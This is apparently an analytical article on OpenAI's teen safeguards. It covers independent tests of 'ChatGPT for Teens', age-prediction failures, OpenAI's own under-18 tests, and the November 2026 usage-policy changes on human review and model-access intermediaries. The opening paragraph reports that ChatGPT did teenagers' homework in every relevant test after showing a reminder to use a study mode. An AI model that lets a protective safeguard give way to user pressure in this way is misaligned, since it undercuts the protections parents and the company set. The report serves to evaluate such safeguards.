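A safeguard can give way to what users want, as happens with homework. OpenAI had promised reminders that steer teenagers towards Study mode, which guides them through a problem with hints. A reminder appeared in 91% of the relevant tests, but in all 80 of those tests ChatGPT then did the homework anyway. Study mode itself often has a "Show me the answer" button. OpenAI says this gives teenagers a choice about how they learn, though it probably also keeps them from switching to a chatbot without the hints.

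The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. That rating seems too strong for the results on sexual content but fairer for the alerts, which parents may rely on. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one and that parents wouldn't notice (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

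Common Sense Media campaigns on these issues, but it also announced in January 2026 that it had joined forces with OpenAI on a youth AI measure. According to its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page, both philanthropy and industry fund the testing. OpenAI saw a draft of the findings and could correct facts, but it had no say over the rating.

### The 19-year-old who said she was 13

Part of the testing bears directly on Beiermeister's argument that OpenAI couldn't keep teenagers away from adult material. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then used them as a child would. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and starting puberty. They also told ChatGPT outright that they were 13.

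ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies. OpenAI's age prediction never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version.

This looks worse than the 12% error rate that the Wall Street Journal reported in March. Suppose there were three such accounts. If the software missed 12% of minors, and each account was a separate chance to catch one, it would miss all three only about once in 580 tries:

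0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0017

But the testers were adults following a script, so their behavior may not have resembled a 13-year-old's, and treating them as adults may in a sense have been correct. The accounts also probably resembled one another, so if the software missed one, it was likely to miss the rest. The test therefore can't be used to estimate a new error rate.

It does show that a user can tell ChatGPT she is 13 and keep her adult account. OpenAI's announcement says that people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" automatically go into the teenage version, but this evidently refers to the age they give at registration, not what they say in a chat. If adult mode had launched with age prediction as its only barrier, accounts like hers would presumably have had access to it.

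### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has also begun to publish test results for under-18s in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, starting in August with *GPT-5.6* (2026). The tests use difficult requests about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which came out on the same day as the institute's findings, has a section on under-18s too. OpenAI says its larger model, GPT-6 Astra, applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" for these users.

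That can be true even if the institute is right. OpenAI's tests cover what a model writes when the user has been identified as a teenager. They don't cover whether a parent gets an alert or whether the company has the right age for the account, the two areas where ChatGPT for Teens did worst. The institute credits OpenAI for publishing tests of its models but points out that the company has published no safety data on the individual features, such as how often the alerts work.

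The product policy team could use such figures to influence launch decisions. Beiermeister could reportedly say only that the safeguards weren't good enough, but her successor, if there is one, could point to a published score and ask why a launch should go ahead before the score improves. Still, OpenAI wouldn't have to delay a launch over a low score unless it also set a minimum and gave somebody the power to enforce it.

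### The November 2026 usage policies

On 21 October, OpenAI published a revision of its usage policies, the document that the team most clearly owns, and gave customers until 20 November to comply. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The changes cover training rival models, protecting children, high-stakes uses and work for governments. The summary does not mention erotica for adults.

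The rule on high-stakes uses suits a company that sells agents. It requires human review when AI takes steps that materially affect someone's rights or safety, including "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions". An agent that files an asylum application without human review would break the rule even if it made no decision about the applicant. The policies also forbid customers from suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials, which closely matches the California law on medical licences.

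Model-access intermediaries now need OpenAI's approval in advance, which is more of a departure. These are services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives as examples model routers, which pass a customer's prompt to one of several companies' models, and AI gateways, which give an organisation a single entry point to several companies' models. A travel app that uses a model to plan trips doesn't need approval, because its customers use the app's own features.

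OpenAI applies penalties to accounts, but if 10,000 people send prompts through one router, it may see only a single customer. It then can't easily warn a user who is writing scam emails, and someone it has banned can return through the router under another name. Approved services must therefore meet OpenAI's safeguard standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement with OpenAI's, which in effect gives them some of the work that OpenAI's reviewers would otherwise do.

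The rule also has commercial benefits for OpenAI. Routers make it easy to switch from OpenAI to a cheaper competitor, and they could help someone collect answers for training a rival model. Being able to refuse approval gives OpenAI some control over both. I think the safety reason is real, but the rule would appeal to OpenAI even without it.

The rule also partly reverses OpenAI's 2022 decision to stop vetting developers in advance, since the company again vets customers first if it can't see their users.

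This approval power is a full decision right, because someone at OpenAI can say no and the service may not go ahead. The policies require "our prior review and approval" but don't specify who gives it. Product policy probably wrote the rule and has the expertise to judge applications. But the applicants are also business customers, some of them large, so sales or legal could just as easily make the final decision.
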